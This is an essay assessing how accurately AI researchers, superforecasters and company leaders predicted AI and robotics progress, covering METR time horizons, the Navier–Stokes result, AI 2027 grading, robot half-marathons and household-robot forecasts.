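Researchers reacted to ChatGPT by moving their forecasts for some digital tasks much earlier, while barely changing those for physical tasks. Grace and colleagues compared answers from 2022 and 2023 among people who had received fixed probabilities. The date for automating AI research moved about 22 years earlier, and the date for writing a bestselling book about six. The dates for laundry, LEGO and truck driving each moved by less than a year, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Researchers had good reason to leave those dates alone, since a chatbot does little to help a robot handle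 objects. But the date for proving publishable theorems also hardly moved, which turned out to be a serious mistake.

### Has a robot won the 5 km race?

The running milestone is a two-legged robot that can "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". The best evidence comes from two half-marathons in Beijing, where humanoid robots ran about 21.1 km on closed roads, separated from human runners by a barrier.

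The first race, in April 2025, did not meet the milestone. Only six of 21 robots finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, fell once, and needed three battery changes. At its average speed, it would have covered 5 km in about 38 minutes. The men's 5 km road record, set in 2021, is 12 minutes and 49 seconds.

A year later, a robot built by Honor, a Chinese phone maker, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human record for a half-marathon. At its average speed of 25 km/h, it would cover 5 km in 11 minutes and 57 seconds.

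The robot must have run at least one 5 km stretch faster than 12:49, the men's 5 km road record set in 2021. If it had taken 12:49 or longer over each of the first four 5 km stretches, those 20 km alone would have taken at least 51 minutes and 16 seconds, which is longer than its time for the whole 21 km race.

The robot's run still differs from the milestone in some ways. The robot may have entered its fastest stretch at full speed, whereas a racer starts from rest, but this would have saved it only a few seconds at most. It beat the times of the world's fastest runners, but they were not in the race. Organizers had also closed and prepared the course, although they do that for elite human runners too.

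Remote control is a more serious objection, because a robot that a person steers shows only that its legs work. Many of the robots in the 2026 race had human operators. Another Honor robot, under remote control, crossed the line first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the rules favored robots that navigated on their own, and the official winner was one of them.

AI Impacts' definition of feasibility removes most of the remaining doubt, because it requires only that a well-funded laboratory could win the race within a year of trying, not that the race has taken place. After April 2026, it would be very hard to argue that Honor could not do so. The fairest verdict is that robots met the milestone about two years before the date researchers gave in 2016, although the question remains open for anyone who requires an actual 5 km race against Olympic runners.

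This result goes against the idea that forecasts about physical machines are always too early. But running may be an unusually favorable case, and a robot that outruns every human can still be bad at handling objects. A running robot touches only the road, its task hardly changes from one step to the next, and engineers can train it for millions of steps in simulation. Assembling LEGO requires finding one small part among hundreds, turning it the right way and pressing it into place without breaking what is already there.

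### The mathematics milestone

Researchers made their largest error about a task that requires no body. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them when an AI, given a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, could solve one without further human input. Its examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Respondents estimated a 50% chance that an AI could do this by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

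Respondents expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2047, three years before they expected machines to solve famous mathematics problems. Human mathematicians occasionally solve such problems, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. About 250 people answered the question about mathematics and 1,714 answered the one about all tasks, so most respondents never had to make the two answers consistent.

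In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast was later still, at 2054 or so, about 30 years away (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

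How bad was that forecast? A 50% chance by 2054 still leaves some chance of an early solution. If the chance is the same every year, it comes to

1 − 2^(−1.75 / 29.5) ≈ 4%

for the first 21 months, where 29.5 is roughly the number of years to the median date. A forecaster who had given that probability would get a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. The Putnam forecast from 2016 looks less bad by the same method. Its date was almost 34 years away, which implies about an 18% chance of success within nine and a half years. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90.

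People who followed AI progress closely did only slightly better on the Millennium problems. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

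The digital successes in essays, Python programs, contest mathematics and research mathematics all came from the same development, large language models and the later versions that work through a problem before answering. Researchers who failed to foresee that development in 2016 were bound to predict all four too late, so the four early arrivals are closer to one big surprise than to four. By the end of 2023, though, respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they still predicted that a famous mathematical proof would come ten years after a robot that could wire a house.

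## Were forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 too slow or too fast?

Most forecasts made since 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks done on a computer. They were too low on test scores, mathematics and company revenue, and superforecasters, who have the best general records, were often the furthest off. Predictions of small effects on GDP and employment have held up so far. Some company leaders promised more progress by the end of 2025 than occurred.

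### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organizers merged the groups so the two sides could argue and revise their forecasts. The rules also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

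By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
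| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Large language models produced all four results in the table, so the results weren't independent. As with the AI Impacts milestones, it is fairer to treat them as one surprise, to which superforecasters gave about a 10% chance on average and experts about 25%. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would see a 10% surprise one time in ten. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts, which would suggest poor calibration, but that calculation is valid only for independent results.

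The table is also weak evidence that the experts were better forecasters than the other group. If its results are counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A habit of expecting little change works well on such questions but badly on AI test scores, which may be why skill at geopolitical forecasting helped so little.

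### METR's time horizon

Many newer forecasts concern the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained software tasks and records how long each task takes them. An AI attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve puts the AI's chance of success at 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which that chance is 80%.

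A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Its chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

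The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the 80% horizon that members of the LEAP panel made in April and May 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

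Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months left in the year takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which was the long-run rate. But *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) calculated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days, or about four and a half months, in 2025.

The experts were even more cautious about longer tasks. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, its old rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to eight hours around September 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow well below its past rate, or many of them never compared their answer with the trend.

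### Todd's review of the last 18 months

In October 2026 Todd compared a range of forecasts, including some Todd had made as a member of the LEAP panel, with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average forecast was well below this | 53% at the end of 2025 |
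| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large yet | Not large yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were above average on both tests but still much too low. Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

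One person chose these comparisons, and several of them reflect the same jump in ability. Makers of AI tests also tend to pick problems that current models fail but later ones might solve, so tests will show faster progress than a sample of everything people do. The figures for work use and revenue are useful because they measure what people did with AI and what they paid for it, and forecasters were too low on those as well.

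The forecasts about the economy are compatible with the ones about revenue, because AI companies can grow much faster than expected for some time before the growth is visible in national statistics. Even if all of that $100 billion were new output from American companies, it would be about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date AI researchers had given for such a result. Even Todd had thought it very unlikely before 2028.

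### Tests and real work

Forecasts that underestimated AI progress on tests may have been more accurate about ordinary work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. They asked models to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

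The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models, including the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, real tasks from its office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies with Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons at 80% success for the same models. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. By these estimates, a model that could reliably handle test tasks that take a person 33 hours could reliably handle only about one hour of OpenAI's real work.

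Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only an enormous error could remove a 33-fold gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend, so the gap has been widening.

### Scoring AI 2027

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. So if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, that alone won't show that their probabilities were bad.

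Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the scenario's numerical predictions by pace, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At that pace, the 16 months since the scenario was published had covered about 11 to 14 months of its timeline.

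The results behind that average varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the prediction was 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

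The forecasters are also grading themselves, and the score depends on choices they make. In February, weighting every prediction equally would have raised the average pace to 75%. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the forecasters' model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

In November one part of the scenario began to look too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. But METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3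 times the historical rate, and at the bottom of that range AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

### What company leaders promised

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

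Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. That prediction was clearly wrong, since in November 2026 METR was still finding work that people did better than AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen, at least across the industry. But Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and the forecast would have been much easier to meet if it covered only Anthropic's engineers rather than all programmers.

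Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might "join the workforce" that year. The site marks this prediction as missed. But Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a very similar passage in *AI 2027*, which predicted that AIs in 2025 would work more like employees, to be "fairly accurate". They cited Anthropic's coding agent, which by September 2025 was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. The verdicts differ mostly because neither prediction included a threshold for the number of agents or the amount of work.

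Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what a company leader expects in six months will take between six and 18 months. If that is right, the leaders' dates were wrong but far more useful than those of the researchers whose forecasts for the mathematics breakthrough were three decades too late. Musk's prediction, already 11 months overdue, fails even under this rule.

### Why so many forecasts came out late

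The simplest cause is extending an old trend after progress has sped up. When Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looks back at a forecast from January 2026, the numbers show how this works. The best 50% time horizon at that point was about five hours, from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. The forecast for a later date is

horizon = 5 hours × 2^(months since November 2025 / months per doubling)

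If the long-run doubling time of seven months held for the 13 months left until the end of 2026, it would give 18 hours. A doubling time of four months, close to the more recent trend, would give 48 hours. Cotra wasn't sure which trend would continue and forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but going from 5 hours to 40 in a year is three doublings, one every four months. The seven-month trend would have reached 40 hours in August 2027, nine months late. At this pace, each further doubling adds three months to the error, so after eight doublings in total the forecast would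 be two years late.

Todd made the same compromise, with forecasts that often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time. In 2025 ryan_greenblatt had seen a fairly strong case for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours, so a forecast that assumed a sharp acceleration would have looked wrong that summer. Cotra may also have overcorrected in March 2026 by guessing that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which now looks too high.

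Errors in METR's data probably don't explain the faster trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same.

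Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Models could therefore pass through that range quickly without improving much, which could have made the trend look faster for a while. But the doubling time kept shrinking after the best models had passed 30 minutes.

The other common mistake is to project test scores in a straight line. Scores can't go above 100% and usually follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Suppose the best score on a new test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. At two points every six months, reaching 50% would take more than 11 more years. But the odds of a correct answer have roughly doubled, from 1:49 to 1:24. If they keep doubling every six months, the score will reach 50% in a little over two years. Todd admits to misreading early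 scores this way.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, which leaves little time to notice the mistake. A test could easily be near the bottom of its curve in one annual survey and near the top in the next.

Straight-line forecasts give dates that are too early when scores are near the top of the curve. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already at 72% when Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted 85%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%.

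### The same forecasters on physical technology

The 2022 tournament also included questions about physical technology, and participants were much too optimistic about it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

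The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four AI results, but further off on both hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps experts in any field expect their technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in energy. The superforecasters weren't specialists in either subject, so they are the better test of whether the same people make opposite mistakes. They underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture.

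Neither of those technologies is a robot or a car, and two questions is a very small sample. LEAP offers a closer comparison. Its experts' forecast for driverless taxis in 2027 looks much too high, while their forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low. Their taxi forecast for 2030 is still roughly on track, so their only mistake about cars may have been expecting the growth too soon.

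## When do experts expect general-purpose robots?

A general-purpose robot can do many different manual tasks in places it was not set up for. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that a reliable household robot would arrive in August 2032. Robot makers have promised useful humanoids much sooner. By early 2026, robots had folded towels for paying customers and tidied bedrooms in homes they had never been in, but none could clean a whole kitchen or assemble flat-pack furniture.

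### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI. For each task they looked for the best robot of any shape, and they set out to judge only what robots could do without human control. They then placed the task at one of five stages:

1. Early research: robots have done only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
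3. Validated in the lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but in few places or in a restricted way.
5. Production deployment: companies use robots for the task commercially, and it pays.

The table gives their findings on six tasks. Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on.

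| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in a workplace designed for the robot |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | 95% over one hour, by the maker's account | About 4 times slower than a worker | Not shown |
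| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans | New homes and new items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow; companies speed up the videos as much as tenfold | New homes and new items |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in the lab | 100% on four rigid connectors, but not inside a case | 27 seconds per connector | Not shown |
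| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws | No figure | Not shown |

Robots do best where a company can arrange the workplace around them, or where small errors don't matter. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but a robot hand reaching for a glass will miss it if it is 10 cm off. This helps explain why driverless taxis reached paying customers before household robots did.

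The rating for warehouse picking is a little generous. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles fragile items such as bags of sweets, but Amazon still described it as a beta version a year before the assessment. Boston Dynamics's Stretch is on sale, but it unloads cardboard boxes and needs an employee to move it into place. The reliability figure comes from interviews rather than published measurements.

Ratings also depend on how the assessors define the task. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed, even though the cables are flexible. If Rivière and Denain had chosen that job to represent cable work, instead of wiring a cramped PC case, cable work would have ranked much higher.

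For laundry, the best evidence comes from DYNA Robotics, whose robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. About 99% of the towels met the quality standard. In a separate test, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, supposedly at 60% of human speed. That percentage is probably too high, because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which would mean that a person needs a full minute to fold one.

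Rivière and Denain argue that slowness is not the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In a workplace, the longer hours only partly make up for the slowness. In 20 hours, a robot four times slower than a person does five hours of human work, less than a normal shift. Slowness matters less in a home, where the robot can fold laundry while the owner is out or asleep.

Reliability is a bigger problem because household jobs have many steps. Suppose cleaning a kitchen takes 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it can notice each failure and try once more, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it will finish about 95% of the time. But the robot can't retry after breaking a glass or burning the onions, which is one reason Rivière and Denain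 put cooking at the early research stage.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Every leading company working on the hardest of these tasks uses a robot foundation model, which developers train on a broad range of data and then adapt to particular jobs. One common kind is the vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions.

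Suppose someone tells a robot to put the cup in the sink. The software divides the camera images into small patches and converts the patches and the words into numbers, which a neural network combines. The network has already been trained on a huge set of captioned pictures, so it can connect the word "cup" with cups that no robot has ever held. The last part of the network produces the movements, also as numbers. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers for each moment, or 350 for one second of movement at 50 moments a second. The motors carry out some or all of that second, the cameras take new pictures, and the calculation starts again.

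In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person controls the robot remotely and does the task hundreds of times, and engineers train the model to reproduce those movements instead of writing rules for steps such as finding a cup's handle. The weakness of this method is that if the robot drifts into a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, it has no example of how to get out.

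Teaching a robot a task can also take a lot of data. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version of the task, it succeeded only 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

Broad training should let robots learn each new task from fewer demonstrations. Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After some further training on each task, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all of them. Companies disagree about where the broad data should come from. SkildAI simulates many types of robot, Generalist AI collects data from real ones, and 1X starts with a model that predicts the future as video, then derives the robot's movements from that video.

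These methods have already surprised the roboticist in Scientific American, who had designed a set of household challenges. He expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a robot that could sense force, but within months the company Physical Intelligence had robots doing both using only cameras. He says he "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers without a sense of touch could do.

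Robots first completed these challenges sooner than the roboticist expected, whereas people usually expect physical machines too early. This is also weak evidence against Brooks's view that robot hands will remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036, partly because today's training mostly ignores touch. But completing a challenge once is much easier than doing it dependably in anyone's house. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at these challenges only about 52% of the time on average. The robot that used a key was also about five times slower than a person, and nobody showed it opening a lock it had not trained on.

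### Robot results from the rest of 2026

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reported that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. This is compatible with Physical Intelligence's 95% success rate on T-shirts, because a company reporting on its own robot usually picks a task and trains for it, while a broad test includes many tasks the robot is bad at. Someone buying a general-purpose robot would care more about the broad test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early.

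Better language models have helped robots, but less than one might expect. Companies already use general language models to plan a robot's work and track its progress, while a separate model controls the arms. In tests that Anthropic had published by August 2026, a language model supervised a vision-language-action model and judged whether its proposed movements would fail. The pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. The robot lost most of its ability when older language models supervised it, but the best recent ones preserved most of that ability and also helped with tasks the robot could not do by itself.

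By October, robots had outrun the human half-marathon record, but an article on Robohub that month concluded that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, and that even folding remained a challenge.

Progress is also hard to measure. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testing a robot takes either large simulations or real hardware, and that someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. One ranking, RoboArena, relies on volunteers to compare pairs of models. Some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could distort the ranking if they dropped the ones that were going badly. Settling a bet about "reliable" robots will involve the same difficulty.

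### How LEAP questions its experts

LEAP, the panel that forecast that 20% of US ride-hailing trips will be driverless in 2030, avoids some of the problems of older surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute sought out prominent people instead of relying on whoever chose to reply. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.

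The panel began in June 2025 and runs for three years, with a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. For many quantities, they give three numbers. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but also gave a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. The institute repeats some questions to see whether the same experts have changed their minds.

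About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Relying only on the best forecaster would therefore still leave a wide range of possible outcomes.

One of the panel's fourth to seventh waves was about robotics, and the institute lists its waves' questions and forecasts on the LEAP website. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast about robots. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.

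But the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The 2050 date is therefore not a forecast for general-purpose robots. They could arrive after such a system, which would not need to be able to handle physical objects, or before it, because a good cleaning robot does not need to outperform most lawyers at legal work.

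### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

One LEAP question does cover physical work. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the slow scenario as one in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies between these two.

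Experts in the survey estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for the world they saw. The average expert's estimates were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% and 28% as the chances of rapid and slow progress, which the survey had not asked for.

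The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects the panel to argue about it, with 25% calling it slow, 50% moderate and 25% rapid. That expert would answer 25% for the rapid scenario, while believing it had no chance of happening. Another expert might think there is a 25% chance of rapid progress so obvious that every panelist would agree, and no chance that anyone would choose "rapid" otherwise. This person would also answer 25%. In general,

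expected share = Σ (chance of each possible world × share of panelists who would choose "rapid" in it)

so the expected share equals the probability only in special cases, for instance when the panel is sure to be unanimous. If the average share is 23%, the chance that at least half the panel will choose "rapid" could be anything from zero to 46%. It can't be higher, because a 46% chance of a 50% share already accounts for the full 23%.

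The phrase "best match" weakens the connection further, because panelists have to pick one of three descriptions. They might choose "rapid" for a world with superb software and clumsy robots if the other two fit even less well. The slow scenario isn't an entirely safe baseline either, because experts dispute some of the progress it assumes on household jobs such as washing dishes.

The panel's later answers also suggest that 23% is too high to be the experts' real probability of rapid progress by 2030. In the eighth wave, the median expert's forecasts implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 25% chance that it comes by then). If the 23% were a real probability, the experts would have thought AI more likely to match the best humans at physical and mental work by 2030 than to surpass most professionals at mental work alone by 2039. The comparison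 is rough, because the 23% is an average and the other figures are medians.

Readers raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, and a writer called titotal discussed it with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute corrected both its report and its forum post, and titotal then published a detailed explanation of the error. In the revised wording, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The numbers did not change, but they don't measure the odds of having superhuman robots by 2030.

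### How much housework could machines do?

A study of housework asked AI experts what percentage of the time spent on each chore could be saved by machines, and the average answer for dishes was 46.8%. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) made a similar error, reporting this average as the share of experts who thought robots would be able to do the dishes within ten years. The World Economic Forum's *Domestic chores could be done by robots 40% of the time* (2023) correctly described the measure as a share of the time spent on 17 household tasks. The average across all of them was 39%.

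News reports also gave the deadline as 2033, ten years after publication. But the researchers surveyed the experts in 2020 and 2021, so the experts' ten-year forecasts end in 2030 or 2031.

Apart from shopping, which people can already do partly with an app, the chores in the news reports got almost the same forecast.

| Chore | Share of time that experts thought machines could save in ten years | Stage in February 2026 |
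|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 59.3% | Not assessed |
| Washing dishes | 46.8% | Dishwasher loading nearly validated in the lab |
| Cooking | 46% | Early research |
| Laundry | 42.9% | Folding validated in the lab |

Rivière and Denain judge that robots are much closer to folding laundry than to cooking, whereas the experts had put cooking slightly ahead. This suggests that in 2020 and 2021 the experts had little idea which chores robots would learn first. Their forecasts could still be right, because the survey counted time saved by any kind of automation, including a machine that stirs and heats a sauce but doesn't chop onions.

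### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them, so its figures do not represent the opinion of roboticists. Their advantage is that they change as news comes in. In October 2025, the median forecast for a reliable household robot was August 2032, less than seven years away.

Driverless cars took longer than that. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course without drivers in a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public 15 years later. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots tidied unfamiliar homes. If that was the equivalent milestone for household robots, the same delay would lead to 2040. To meet the 2032 date, household robots would have to develop about twice as fast as driverless cars did.

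Household robots could develop faster than self-driving cars did. A slow robot arm can drop a sock without endangering anyone, so companies can put imperfect machines into homes and improve them there. They also start with far better AI than carmakers had in 2005. But a household robot has to do dozens of jobs, while a car does only one. For optimists and skeptics alike, the comparison makes 2032 look somewhat early only if they accept 2025 as the starting point, and a skeptic could say that robots have not yet had their equivalent of the desert race for self-driving cars.

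In a second forecast, from October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that before 2030 a company would sell a general-purpose robot that could learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000. By July 2026, the probability had risen to 74%, with 112 forecasters on the question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning...*

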